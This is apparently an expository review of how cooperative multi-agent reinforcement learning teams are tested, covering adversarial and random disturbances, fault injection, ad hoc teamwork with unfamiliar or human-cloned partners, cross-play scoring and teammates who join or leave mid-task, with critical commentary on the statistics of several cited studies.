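Ranking teams by their worst case instead of their average can reverse the order. Suppose the wind is equally likely to come from any of ten directions, and one crew earns 90 points in nine of them and nothing in the tenth. Its average is 81. A crew that earns 70 in every wind has a lower average but a far better worst case. Both measures cover only the disturbances that the tester included, but the average also requires a probability for each one, which is often a guess. The worst case doesn't require probabilities, but a single extreme disturbance can decide the result.

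Testers can rarely check every disturbance, so they search for the worst case. The search may miss it, so the team's true minimum score may be lower than the published one. Li and colleagues' formula takes an average, but several of their disturbances are attacks that search for bad cases. For changes in the environment, they run 50 episodes with random settings and report the lowest score. Running more episodes can only lower that score or leave it unchanged, and an unlucky start could cause it as easily as a difficult setting.

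### How a disturbance test works

A typical test has five steps:

1. Train a team on the unaltered benchmark, freeze its policy and record its average score.
2. Choose where the disturbance enters: the observations, the actions or the physics.
3. Choose how to generate it: at random or with an attacker.
4. Choose its size and which agents it affects.
5. Run the frozen team again and compare the scores.

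For observations, the tester adds a small error $\delta$ to the numbers an agent receives, usually with a limit such as $|\delta| \le \epsilon$ for each number. If an agent is at a scaled distance of 0.50 from an enemy and $\epsilon = 0.05$, it may observe any distance from 0.45 to 0.55. For actions, the tester mixes the agent's policy $\pi$ with a disturbed one, $\hat{\pi}$:

$$\epsilon\hat{\pi} + (1-\epsilon)\pi.$$

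With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the agent follows the disturbed policy about one time in ten. To disturb the physics, the tester changes quantities such as mass or friction. Chen and colleagues also test delays between a decision and its execution. In their walking task, a balancing robot that reacts late falls over, so delays reduce the agent's score by about two-thirds.

Attackers differ in how far ahead they plan. A greedy attacker picks whatever does the most immediate damage, for example by altering an observation so that the agent's choice of action changes as much as possible. A learned attacker is a reinforcement learner whose reward is the negative of the team's reward. Since the team's policies are frozen, the attacker can treat the team as part of its environment and learn as a single agent would. It can then plan when to attack, for instance by leaving a robot alone until a mistake would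 do the most damage.

Researchers still build benchmarks that add noise. *OmniPiano* (2026), in which simulated hands play the piano, lets testers disturb observations, actions, rewards, gravity, friction and the hands' starting position, separately or together. These disturbances don't change the fingering targets, so the agents are always trying to play the same piece.

### Early tests on StarCraft

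Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran what they describe as the first such test of a cooperative team. They used a five-against-five battle in SMAC, the StarCraft benchmark. They trained an attacker to find which actions by one unit would hurt its team most, then altered that unit's observations until it chose those actions. The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%.

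In the same paper, the team won only 3.4% of its battles when the unit acted at random, so most of the drop in win rate required no clever attack. The average return fell less sharply, from 20 to 11.1 with random actions and to 9.4 with the attack. In an even battle, losing one useful fighter may be enough to turn nearly every win into a loss. Removing the unit would have shown how much of the damage came from being outnumbered and how much from confused teammates.

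There is some evidence that a faulty agent can confuse its teammates. *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (2022) describes a StarCraft battle in which one unit started to act at random and a teammate then stopped acting sensibly too. This is only one example, but tests of cooperation should look for this kind of failure.

In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared two training methods, QMIX and MAPPO, over 32 games per test. When they altered the observations in the five-unit battle, QMIX's win rate fell from 96.9% to 9.4%, and MAPPO's from 100% to 65.6%. When they reversed the sign of the highest 10% of rewards during training, neither method won a game, and the units learned to run away. This reward test produces a badly trained team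 instead of disturbing a well-trained one. *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later concentrated its attacks on the agents that matter most to their team.

### Agents that malfunction

An agent can also fail without an attacker, for example because a motor sticks. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a fault test by four choices: which agent fails, what it does instead, how often it fails, and whether the faults in the test match those in training.

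MARTA, a training method from Mguni and colleagues, adds a "switcher" that learns to trigger faults when they would do the most harm. The switcher receives a penalty for each fault, so it triggers them only at critical moments, such as when vehicles reach a junction. The other agents learn to cope with these faults. In Level-Based Foraging, where agents combine their levels to collect food, MARTA raised the final return under faults by 44.6% over the same algorithm without it. In SMACv2, the revised StarCraft benchmark, the gain was 114.9% with three units and 9.3% with eight. This difference fits Mguni and colleagues' explanation that a single failure matters more in a small team, which has fewer agents to compensate for it.

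MARTA and a rival method called EIR did about equally well when one fixed agent failed, with the same fault pattern in training and testing. MARTA did better when any agent could fail at any step, a pattern that differed from training. Only the second comparison gives much evidence about faults that the designers did not prepare the team for. Even then, the test draws faults afresh at each step, so a failed agent stays in the team and may work normally again at the next step.

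*Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses attention to help each agent's network focus on information about the fault, and releases an open platform for testing fault tolerance.

### Thirteen disturbances in 18 tasks

These studies each cover a few disturbances, mostly in games. Li and colleagues compared 13 disturbances in 18 tasks from four environments:

- **DexHand** (six tasks): two robot hands catch, turn or stack objects.
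- **Quads** (six tasks): drones fly to their goals without colliding.
- **Traffic** (three tasks): agents control traffic lights or the speed of cars in a line.
- **Voltage** (three tasks): between 6 and 38 solar-power inverters keep a power grid's voltage within safe limits.

The paper's "real-world environments" are simulators based on physical robots or on real traffic and power data.

| What Li and colleagues disturbed | How | Which agents | Number |
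|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Random noise, greedy attack or learned attack | All ($\epsilon = 0.1$) or one ($\epsilon = 0.2$) | 6 |
| Actions | Random actions, greedy attack or learned attack | All ($\epsilon = 0.1$) or one ($\epsilon = 0.2$) | 6 |
| Environment | Lowest score from 50 random settings | All | 1 |

They used three training algorithms: MAPPO, the closely related HAPPO, and MADDPG, which comes from the same paper as the Multi-Particle Environments. They also varied 15 hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the size of the neural network. Changing one at a time gave 34 variants.

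Each variant received 27 scores: one without a disturbance, 13 for robustness and 13 for resilience. With five random seeds (separate training runs), this makes $5 \times 27 \times 18 \times 34 = 82{,}620$ experiments. These are evaluations of $5 \times 18 \times 34 = 3{,}060$ versions of a team.

The environment disturbance mixes changes to the surroundings with changes to the scoring. For the drones, it includes the size of obstacles, the reward for collisions and the length of the episode. For the power grid, it includes the voltage limits. When a disturbance changes the scoring, a team's score can fall even if its behavior stays the same.

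### Does a better team withstand more?

Li and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean a team's return without disturbances. Under mild disturbances, teams that cooperated better were also more robust and resilient, so training for the ordinary benchmark helped with both. This link weakened as the disturbances did more damage.

The links between cooperation and both robustness and resilience weakened as disturbances became more severe. The correlation between this weakening and the severity of the disturbance was 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience. These figures don't measure how strong the links themselves were.

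Part of the pattern follows from the formula. As a disturbance shrinks to zero, $J^{\text{robust}}$ becomes the ordinary return, so a strong correlation between the two under mild noise is unsurprising. That correlation doesn't show that good teams lose a smaller share of their performance. The ordinary score is still a poor guide to which team will do best under a severe disturbance.

*RobustRLlib* has a similar result for single agents. Chen and colleagues found that methods for training robust agents beat standard methods by 10.3 points at the mildest of four levels of disturbance but by only 5.1 at the most severe. Both groups' scores fell as the disturbance became more severe.

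Li and colleagues found that no algorithm was significantly better overall, but MADDPG was more robust to disturbed actions, and MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to disturbed observations. They suggest that MADDPG handled disturbed actions better because it adds random noise to its actions throughout training. If so, its advantage comes from training under conditions similar to the test.

### The effect of training settings

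In 9 of the 18 tasks, hyperparameters affected the results more than the choice of algorithm did. Several of the findings go against common practice, although some of them changed when Li and colleagues looked at settings in combination:

| Setting | On its own | Combined with other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Faster learning for the critic (the network that estimates future reward) | Helped | Helped |
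| Early stopping (keeping the best version of the team, not the last) | Helped | Helped |
| Leaky ReLU (a function inside the network that lets weak negative signals through) | Helped | Slightly negative |
| No GAE (a common way to estimate how good an action was) | Helped | Negative |
| No PopArt (a method that rescales the critic's targets) | Helped | Helped |
| Parameter sharing (one network for all agents) | Usually hurt | Helped when agents were alike |

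Li and colleagues directly measured the effect of early stopping in combination with other settings by comparing the last version of each team with the best one. The other entries for combinations come from a regression that estimates how much each setting contributed to the joint result. The regression weakens the case for the paper's general advice to use Leaky ReLU and switch off GAE. Whether to switch off GAE also depends on the task. In a simulated running task outside the main study, switching it off cut the return from about 19,300 to 6,600.

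With the best settings for each task, cooperation improved by an average of 52.6%, robustness by 34.8% and resilience by 60.3%. These gains are probably overstated, because Li and colleagues chose the settings by their scores on the same measures. Early stopping has the same problem, because it keeps the version with the highest sum of cooperation, robustness and resilience. A stricter test would use some disturbances to choose the settings and different ones to measure the results.

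Applying the chosen settings to ERNIE, a method designed for robust training, raised robustness by 65.8%. This is better evidence because the settings had been picked using other methods, but the test still involved the same kinds of disturbance.

### How far robustness carries over

Li and colleagues tested whether robustness to one disturbance carries over to others by calculating how strongly the scores under each pair of disturbances correlated. Correlations were lower between observation, action and environment disturbances than within these types. They were also lower between disturbances that affect one agent and those that affect all. Li and colleagues conclude that the types are "uncorrelated" and that robustness does not generalise across them.

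Li and colleagues used analysis of variance, which tests whether groups have different averages. Their evidence supports the claim that correlations are lower across types than within a type, but not the stronger claim that correlations across types are zero. If the average correlation were 0.9 within types and 0.5 across them, the test could give the same result, and a correlation of 0.5 would still be useful to a tester.

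Another of the paper's results makes a zero correlation unlikely for at least some pairs of robustness types. Robustness to the environment disturbance correlated with cooperation at more than 0.88. If robustness to some mild observation noise also correlated with cooperation at 0.88 across the same teams, the two types of robustness would have to correlate with each other at $2 \times 0.88^2 - 1 \approx 0.55$ or more.

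The statistics also seem to count each pair of disturbances twice. The published figures for the comparison between types imply 156 correlations, but 13 disturbances form only 78 distinct pairs. Counting each pair once would roughly halve the test statistic for robustness, from 9.53 to about 4.7, which is still significant at the 5% level. The comparison between one agent and all agents appears to have the same problem. Correcting it would reduce the statistics from 4.36 to about 2.2 for robustness and from 7.00 to about 3.5 for resilience, both below the significance threshold of about 4.

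None of the teams in this analysis had trained against a disturbance, so the correlations show only whether a team that happens to do well under one disturbance also does well under another. They do not show whether training a team to withstand noisy actions also helps it when its cameras are blurred. On that question, Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which teams trained against disturbed actions remained vulnerable to disturbed observations. Differences between algorithms may also account for part of the low correlations, since MADDPG did better with one type of disturbance and the other two algorithms did better with another.

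The advice to test each type separately is still sound, and Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with single agents. The type of disturbance a method was designed to withstand did not reliably predict where it did best. When they combined several disturbances, the two strongest methods fell to less than half of their undisturbed scores, lower than under any single disturbance. Separate tests can therefore miss failures that appear only when disturbances are combined.

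None of the 13 disturbances in the study by Li and colleagues changes the team's task or brings in a new partner. The closest to a new partner is the learned attack on one agent's actions, in which an adversary controls a robot for part of the time (or all of it, according to the paper's appendix). That robot works against the team, and the others do best to limit the damage. A robot from another manufacturer that works toward the team's goal but always passes on the other side is a different problem, because its teammates could do well if they learned its habits.

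## Replacing teammates with unfamiliar ones

A tester can find out how a team copes with a robot from another manufacturer by replacing one member with an agent the others have never encountered. The task, rules and reward stay the same.

### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Stone, Kaminka and colleagues set out the problem of ad hoc teamwork in 2010. The designer controls one agent, the ego agent, which has to cooperate with teammates it has not met and could not coordinate with beforehand. In their test, a complete team first does the task, then the ego agent replaces a randomly chosen member.

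Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2025) still use this procedure in *RecBayes*. They distinguish recognising a team that the agent has met before from adapting to one it has not. Their own agent only has to recognise. It learns a policy $\pi^k$ for each of $K$ known teams, keeps a running estimate $p_t(k)$ of the probability that it is now working with team $k$, and mixes the policies in those proportions:

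$$\pi_t(a \mid h_t) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_t(k)\, \pi^k(a \mid h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is everything the agent has seen and done so far. If it is 90% sure that its teammates always go for the nearest food, it mostly follows the policy for that team. With a team that is not on the list, it can only blend the policies it has. A test whose teammates all come from the list therefore gives no evidence about adaptation.

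Zero-shot coordination, which Hu and colleagues introduced with the lever game, is a narrower problem than ad hoc teamwork. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) describes it as cooperation between agents that trained separately but with the same algorithm. In ad hoc teamwork, the partner may come from any algorithm or be a person. A designer who chooses the algorithm for both players of the lever game can make them both pick the tenth lever, which gives a reward of 0.9. But if the partner is somebody else's agent and always pulls lever 3, pulling the tenth lever gives no reward. If there are more rounds, the ego agent would do better to watch its partner and then pull lever 3 too.

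Some papers use these terms differently. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) calls zero-shot coordination a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which the agent does not adapt. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for cooperation with any unseen partner. How testers made the partners is a better guide to what a test measures than whether they call it zero-shot coordination or ad hoc teamwork.

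### Training teammates and test teammates

The usual test has three stages:

1. Build a set of training teammates, by hand or with a learning algorithm.
2. Train the ego agent with teammates drawn from that set.
3. Freeze the ego agent and score it with held-out teammates, which took no part in its training.

*JaxAHT* (2026), a software library from researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and Google, writes the score as

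$$J_{\text{AHT}}(\pi_e) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{-e} \sim \mathcal{P}_{\text{eval}}}\big[J(\pi_e, \pi_{-e})\big].$$

Here $\pi_e$ is the ego agent's policy, $\pi_{-e}$ the policies of its teammates, $J$ the team's expected return and $\mathcal{P}_{\text{eval}}$ a distribution over the test teammates. Testers normally make all test teammates equally likely, so the score is a plain average.

Much of the research concerns how to create the teammates that an agent trains with. Fictitious co-play trains many self-play teams from different random seeds and keeps earlier copies of each, so the agent trains with both weak and skilled partners. CoMeDi, a later method, trains teammates one after another and rewards each for playing well with itself but badly with its predecessors. Because this could produce teammates that sabotage the game when they detect an unfamiliar partner, CoMeDi also rewards them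 for recovering from situations in which two conventions have mixed.

### Cross-play

Researchers who have trained several teams separately can also test them on one another. They pair each agent with partners from every run and enter the returns in a matrix. The diagonal holds the self-play scores and the remaining entries are cross-play. If the runs used the same algorithm and differed only in their random seeds, this is inter-seed cross-play. For $n$ runs of a two-player game, the score is

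$$\text{XP} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} J\big(\pi_1^{(i)}, \pi_2^{(j)}\big),$$

where $\pi_1^{(i)}$ is the first player from run $i$ and $\pi_2^{(j)}$ the second player from run $j$.

Suppose the two robots must both swerve left or both swerve right. If three of five runs learn "left" and two learn "right", 8 of the 20 pairs from different runs match, so the cross-play score is 0.4. If four runs learn "left" and one learns "right", the score is 0.6. The expected score is 0.5, which five runs can never produce, so small differences between methods mean little when there are only a few seeds.

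A high inter-seed score shows that a method reaches compatible policies every time, but not that those policies work with other teammates. For example, if a designer added a tiny bonus for swerving left, every run would learn to swerve left and score 1 in cross-play, but each robot would crash into an unfamiliar robot that always swerves right.

Cross-play between different methods tests agents with a wider range of partners, but Wang and colleagues consider it unfair. Each method supplies test partners for the others, and some of those partners may resemble one method's training partners but not another's. Adding a method to the comparison also changes every method's average score.

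### Scoring against the best response

A low return can mean that the ego agent cooperates badly or that its teammate is too clumsy for anyone to do well with. To separate these cases, testers compare the ego agent with the teammate's best response, the policy that earns the highest return with that teammate. Wang and colleagues proposed dividing one return by the other:

$$\frac{J(\pi_e, \pi_{-e})}{J(\text{BR}(\pi_{-e}), \pi_{-e})}.$$

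Suppose the ego agent earns a return of 150 out of a possible 200 with teammate A and 36 out of a possible 40 with teammate B.

| | With A | With B | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible return | 200 | 40 | 120 | 40 |
| Agent's return | 150 | 36 | 93 | 36 (B) |
| Normalised return | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.825 | 0.75 (A) |
| Normalised, if A really allows 240 | 0.625 | 0.90 | 0.7625 | 0.625 (A) |

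The raw mean depends mostly on A. The raw worst case is B, even though the agent gets 90% of the possible return with that teammate. After normalisation, both teammates count equally and the worst case is A, where the agent gets only 75% of the possible return.

The last row shows what happens if the tester has underestimated the best-response score for A. The agent's behaviour and its raw mean of 93 are the same, but its true normalised mean is 0.7625. Such an error can also change which agent wins. Suppose a rival earns 128 with A and 40 with B. If the best-response score for A is 200, the rival's normalised mean is 0.82, slightly below the first agent's 0.825. If that score is 240, the rival's mean is 0.767, slightly above the first agent's 0.7625.

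How testers combine the scores matters too. Wang and colleagues average only the middle half of the normalised scores. This makes the result more stable, but it leaves out the agent's worst quarter of scores, which a buyer worried about accidents would want to see first.

### JaxAHT's comparison

Running this test carefully takes a lot of computation, because it involves training teammates, ego agents and best responses, each several times. *JaxAHT* speeds this up by running both the games and the learning on a graphics processor. Training 300 copies of one method took 126 minutes, compared with an estimated 202 hours using older software. A single copy trained only about five times faster.

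The library includes test teammates for Level-Based Foraging, Overcooked and Hanabi. Some follow hand-written rules. One forager, for example, picks two squares next to an item of food and moves to one only after its teammate has occupied the other. Other teammates were trained with reinforcement learning, and some imitate people, including 180 participants who played 1,299 games of Level-Based Foraging for the project. When the researchers paired every teammate with every estimated best response, teammates generally scored higher with their own best response than with another teammate's, so most of them call for different behaviour, though there was some overlap, especially among teammates of the same kind.

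The comparison covered seven methods that generate training teammates, three of which train the ego agent at the same time, and three ways of training an ego agent with a given set of teammates. The five tasks were two sizes of Level-Based Foraging, two Overcooked kitchens and a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks. For each method and task, the researchers tried up to 140 combinations of settings, or all 90 for FCP. They chose the best combination using a separate set of validation teammates, which kept the test teammates held out. Competing methods then received the same amount of training, and each ran with five seeds.

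Scores varied widely with the settings alone, so a new method can beat an old one simply because its inventors tuned it more carefully. This may have skewed earlier comparisons. FCP, a 2021 method that later ones set out to improve on, was still among the three strongest, along with CoMeDi and ROTATE, which keeps creating teammates that expose the ego agent's current weaknesses. Each of the three won at least one task, and no method won them all.

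*JaxAHT* also compared ordinary training with two methods that explicitly model the teammate, LIAM and MeLIBA. Both summarise the teammate's behaviour so far and feed the summary to the ego agent's policy. The summaries made little or no difference in Level-Based Foraging and clearly hurt performance in small Hanabi. In Overcooked, MeLIBA did much better than ordinary training in both kitchens, and LIAM did better in one. The researchers attribute this to the cooks' need for complementary roles. An agent should deliver dishes if its teammate only carries onions, and carry onions if its teammate only delivers. This explanation is plausible, but Overcooked was the only one of the three games with such roles, and it differs from the others in many other ways. Varying the roles within one game would test the explanation better.

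Some ego agents earned more with a teammate than that teammate's estimated best response did. The researchers had estimated each best response by training an agent from scratch with that teammate alone. They attribute the shortfall to this narrow training, since an agent that has trained with many partners can bring useful skills to a difficult one. The difference in training length may also have contributed, as the best responses trained for 10 million steps and the ego agents for at least 30 million. The researchers therefore raised each estimate to the highest return that any agent had earned with that teammate. The true best return may be higher still, probably most of all for teammates that are hard to learn with, so the comparison may overstate how well agents do with those teammates.

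### Choosing the test partners

The suite in *JaxAHT* gets its variety from using several sources. Wang and colleagues instead specify what kinds of behaviour they want. They train each partner on the game's usual reward $r$ plus a bonus or penalty for certain events:

$$r_{\mathbf{w}}(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) = r(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) + \phi(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)^{\top} \mathbf{w}.$$

The vector $\phi$ records which events have just happened, such as a cook putting an onion in a pot, and the weights $\mathbf{w}$ set how much the partner gains or loses from each. The usual reward stays in the formula so that partners don't sabotage the game.

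This produces many candidates, some of which are redundant. A cook who fetches onions clockwise and one who fetches them anticlockwise look different, but both may need a partner who serves the soup. Wang and colleagues therefore select partners whose *best responses* differ. They describe each best response by how often the events occur, put the similarities between best responses in a matrix and look for the set of partners with the largest determinant. For two best responses with similarity $c$, on a scale from 0 to 1, this is

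$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & c \\ c & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1 - c^2.$$

Two partners score between 0, if their best responses are identical, and 1, if their best responses are unrelated. A similarity of 0.9 gives only 0.19, so near-duplicates add little. The suite also includes copies of the chosen partners from earlier in their training, to vary skill.

With these partners, existing methods fell further short of the best response when the partner was an expert than when it was moderately skilled. The toolkit's results also showed that the Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages kitchens are poor tests. Even self-play agents did well there with unseen partners, so the scores barely separated the methods. *JaxAHT* left both out of its comparison for this reason.

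Hinckeldey and colleagues show how much the split between training and test partners matters. In *Assistax*, a simulated robot helps a simulated person with tasks such as eating or washing. The simulated people differ in how hard and how fast they want the robot to touch them, how much they mind repeated new contacts and, in some tasks, how well they can move an arm. Each task has 630 of these people, and the robot trained with only the five who cared most about speed before being tested with the other 625.

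The robot did clearly worse with the test partners, almost entirely because it failed to meet their preferences. Its observations included those preferences, so the test shows more about acting on unfamiliar requests than about working out a stranger's habits. Hinckeldey and colleagues chose this split to be hard, and the gap shrank considerably when they trained with more partners or picked the training partners at random. The number of unseen partners, 625, means little unless the reader knows how the testers chose the five.

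### Language models as partners

Agents built on language models can talk, so they can try to agree on a convention during the task. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tests how well 32 models do this. Two agents receive the same 6-by-6 maze, but each sees only about half of the squares. They have up to 50 turns to find a route and must agree on every move. Nobody tells them how to describe a position. Another model reads the conversation and extracts the route. The score is the share of the distance to the goal that the agents cover. If the shortest route has eight steps and they stop two steps short, they score $(8-2)/8 = 0.75$.

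As a control, each model also solved mazes alone with both half-maps. This tests whether it can combine the information, so a lower score in a pair points to a problem with cooperation. Nearly all the models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves, and small models distilled from larger ones often did much worse. Davidson and colleagues think the limits on conversation length are unlikely to have caused the drop.

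The copies had not learned conflicting conventions through separate training, so when they failed, it was often because they had not established a shared one. In one conversation, an agent gave positions as row and column, and its copy read them as column and row. The misunderstanding was not immediately clear because the start and goal, (1,1) and (5,5), are the same in either order.

When two different models worked together, their score depended on which one sent the first message. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. o3 tended to begin by defining a coordinate system and requesting the missing squares, but when it went second it partly copied its partner's vaguer style. A single opening message from o3 also helped two weaker models that then finished the maze without it. When o3 joined partway through instead,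 it helped less the longer the weak models had already been talking.

These models date from 2025 or earlier and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the sizes of the gaps are out of date. The comparison between working alone and working in a pair is still useful, and Davidson and colleagues suggest applying it to coding agents that each see only some of a project's files. The maze leaves out one difficulty of working with strangers, that a real partner may be unable or unwilling to discuss how it works.

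### Held-out partners and real ones

Test partners can be new to the ego agent and different from one another, yet unlike the partners it will work with after deployment. Suppose half the partners in a test pass on the left and half on the right. Agent X scores 1.0 with the first group and 0.6 with the second, while agent Y scores 0.5 and 0.9, so X averages 0.8 and Y averages 0.7. In a warehouse where nine in ten robots pass on the right, Y would average 0.86 and X only 0.64. A tester who knows the real proportions can correct for this by weighting the scores. Weighting cannot help if some of the warehouse robots behave in a way that no test partner does, such as stopping whenever another robot comes near.

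Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, measured how much an agent's score depends on how its test partners were trained. In their version of a spacecraft-landing game, the ego agent fires the main engine and its partner fires the side thrusters. They created four families of partners, each with a different training procedure. With one exception, they tested ego agents only on partners the agents had not trained with, which is the usual standard for held-out partners. FCP agents averaged 280.1 points with new partners from the family they had trained with, but 232.6 with the other three families. Agents from population-based training, in which a group of agents learns together, fell from 277.9 to 242.9.

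Part of each drop comes from one difficult family, whose members have human-like reaction times and limited perception. Every ego agent scored lowest with this family, including the agents that had trained with it. The published averages imply that without it the drop would be a little over 20 points instead of 47.6 for FCP, and about 10 instead of 34.9 for population-based training. Dividing scores by the best response's score would have helped to separate partners that are hard to play with from those that are merely unfamiliar. This family may still be the most relevant one for an agent that will work with people. In a pilot with 20 human players, its members played more like people than agents without these limits did, but they were still about 3.5 times further from the human players than two groups of those players were from each other.

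The same concern applies to *JaxAHT*. Its learned test teammates come from four training methods. Three of these are also in the comparison, and FCP uses the fourth to build its training teammates. The individual test teammates are new, but some ego agents have trained with similar ones. The COLE method did best with test teammates from the fourth method, probably because its own training partners were similar.

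Tests also tend to cover only some of the ways unfamiliar teammates can differ. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) points out that test teammates have mostly differed only in style, and that nearly all of this research gives all agents the same reward. But a delivery robot whose owner rewards it for speed would share only part of a warehouse team's goal.

Testers can at least use partners that don't come from the training procedures. *ConventionPlay* (2026) includes hand-written partners built independently of any training population. Some are stubborn and go along with the ego agent's choice only if it is one of the few they can handle. The ego agent is less likely to have trained with similar partners, but the designer still has to think of them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their suite. They assume that a reward function can describe each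 future partner, but concede that a designer can hardly list every event that might matter.

### Partners copied from people

If the future partners are people, a tester can base the test partners on recordings of how people play. Dizdarević and colleagues did this for Hanabi in their challenge, AH2AC2. They used 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online platform to train networks to predict each player's next move, which is called behavioural cloning. Clones tend to fail in situations that the recordings don't cover, and the three-player clones scored zero in about 70% of their games with one another. The researchers then trained the clones further through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the human-like policy, and zero scores almost disappeared.

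Anyone can enter an agent, but the partners stay on the organisers' server. Entrants register in advance, receive 3,079 recorded games to learn from and get a single evaluation of 1,000 games, which makes it hard to tune an agent to these particular partners. The first two-player results were as follows:

| Agent | Mean score out of 25 |
|---|---|
| The human-trained partners with each other | 22.76 |
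| Off-belief learning | 21.04 |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 |
| FCP | 14.01 |
| Other-play | 13.91 |
| Self-play | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the players' conventions | 9.91 |
| Clone trained on the released games | 2.12 |

Off-belief learning came first among the entrants, and it used no human games. It starts from an agent trained to take hints literally, and later versions learn to read more into them. Other-play, which Hu and colleagues proposed along with the lever game, had a median score of 19 but a mean of 13.91, so it often played well but also failed completely in many games. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 language model, played only 100 games. It had the highest score with three players, where off-belief learning did not take part.

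These partners are more realistic than another set of self-play agents, but they represent a particular group of people, because all the recorded games follow the conventions that one online community teaches its members. In games they had not seen, the two-player partners predicted the human move 63% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be reasonable alternative moves, but others may be mistakes. Dizdarević and colleagues had not tested the partners with actual people, which they call the ultimate validation.

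Copies can also lose the rarer habits of the people they imitate. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, calculated how often each Hanabi play should fail if players took hints literally. People who share conventions fail less often, and the difference in percentage points measures how much the conventions help. A clone trained on 1,700 human games did well on a common convention, with a difference of about 60 points. In one rarer situation, where a colour hint about one card tells the partner to play another, the difference was 61 points for people and roughly zero for the clone. An ego agent that never understood such hints would not score lower for it when playing with the clone.

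Fukushima and Puphal did not test the partners in AH2AC2, which learned from far more games than this clone and had further training. More data may well solve the problem, since clones of an artificial player imitated it steadily more faithfully as the number of games rose from 1,858 to 20,000. But data are scarce in Overcooked. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, the test clone for each kitchen learned from only three to five of the recordings that Carroll and colleagues released.

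The most direct check is whether artificial partners rank training methods in the same order as people do. Wang and colleagues compared rankings of five methods in two Overcooked kitchens. In this table, 1 means the same order as with human players and 0 means no relation:

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| *ZSC-Eval* partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Clones of people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
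| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The self-play agents did worst in both kitchens, which fits the concern about testing agents on partners like those they trained with. But the comparison covers only five methods, and self-play came last with every kind of partner. With self-play fixed in last place, a random order of the other four methods would reach 0.90 or better one time in six. The clones' score is lower in Counter Circuit because they swapped the methods that people ranked first and third.

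Tests with people avoid the need for a stand-in and are feasible for short games. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) collected data from 119 participants, who each played three four-minute rounds of an Overcooked-style game with different agents. Its new agent scored significantly higher than two existing ones. Results can depend on the kitchen. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), a new method was 38% better than the previous best with human partners in a complex kitchen but not significantly better in Counter Circuit, where both may have been close to the maximum score. Simmons and colleagues plan to have 100 people play with all four kinds of ego agent from their landing game and check whether the agents rank in the same order as in cross-play.

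Recordings and volunteers help little when the future partner is a machine that nobody has built yet. The tester has to guess the behavior of a robot that another manufacturer will release next year, and an average score over today's test partners is only as reliable as that guess.

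## Teammates who join and leave during the task

An agent has time to learn an unfamiliar partner's habits if the partner stays for the whole episode. But in a real warehouse, a robot might leave to recharge while it is helping another robot move a shelf, and a different one might take its place. Researchers test whether agents can handle such changes by altering benchmarks so that agents enter and leave during an episode.

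### What breaks when the team changes size

A network with a fixed number of inputs has no room for an extra teammate unless the designer reserves slots and fills the empty ones with placeholders. Even then, the network learns nothing about a slot that stays empty throughout training. In *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, Rahman, Höpner and colleagues (2020) reduced this problem in their baseline methods by giving each arriving teammate a random slot. Every slot then holds a real teammate at some point, although the network still never trains with all of them full at once.

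The value of an action also depends on who is present. In Level-Based Foraging, loading an item that needs two agents earns a reward only while the partner is there to help. An agent that ignores whether its partner is present can only learn the action's average value with and without the partner.

Rewards can also arrive after the agent that earned them has gone. A learning algorithm can credit such an agent by using an absorbing state, but Cohen and colleagues point out that the same absorbing state can precede success or failure, so the later return is hard to predict from it. In their method, MA-POCA, the critic uses attention to process only the agents still active. Suppose a robot's last action before it is destroyed brings no immediate reward, but the critic predicts that the survivors will earn 10 points from the next step onward. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the action's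 estimated value is $0 + 0.99 \cdot 10 = 9.9$.

That figure still doesn't show how much the robot contributed, because its teammates might have done well anyway. MA-POCA therefore subtracts the average value the critic predicts if the robot chooses again from its policy while its teammates act as before. If that average is 6, the robot's action gets a credit of 3.9. MA-POCA clearly outperformed the methods it was compared with on two tasks where agents appear or die, and also did better on two standard coordination tasks.

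### Open ad hoc teamwork

In open ad hoc teamwork, the ego agent, or learner, has teammates who can enter or leave at any time without notice. Rahman and colleagues model this as an open stochastic Bayesian game, which has these elements:

- $N$, the set of possible agents, of which only some are present at each step.
- $S$ and $A$, the states and the actions.
- $\Theta$, the types. A type is a teammate's way of behaving, such as always heading for the nearest food.
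- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, the learner's reward.
- $P$, which gives the probability of each possible next state together with the agents who will be present and their types.

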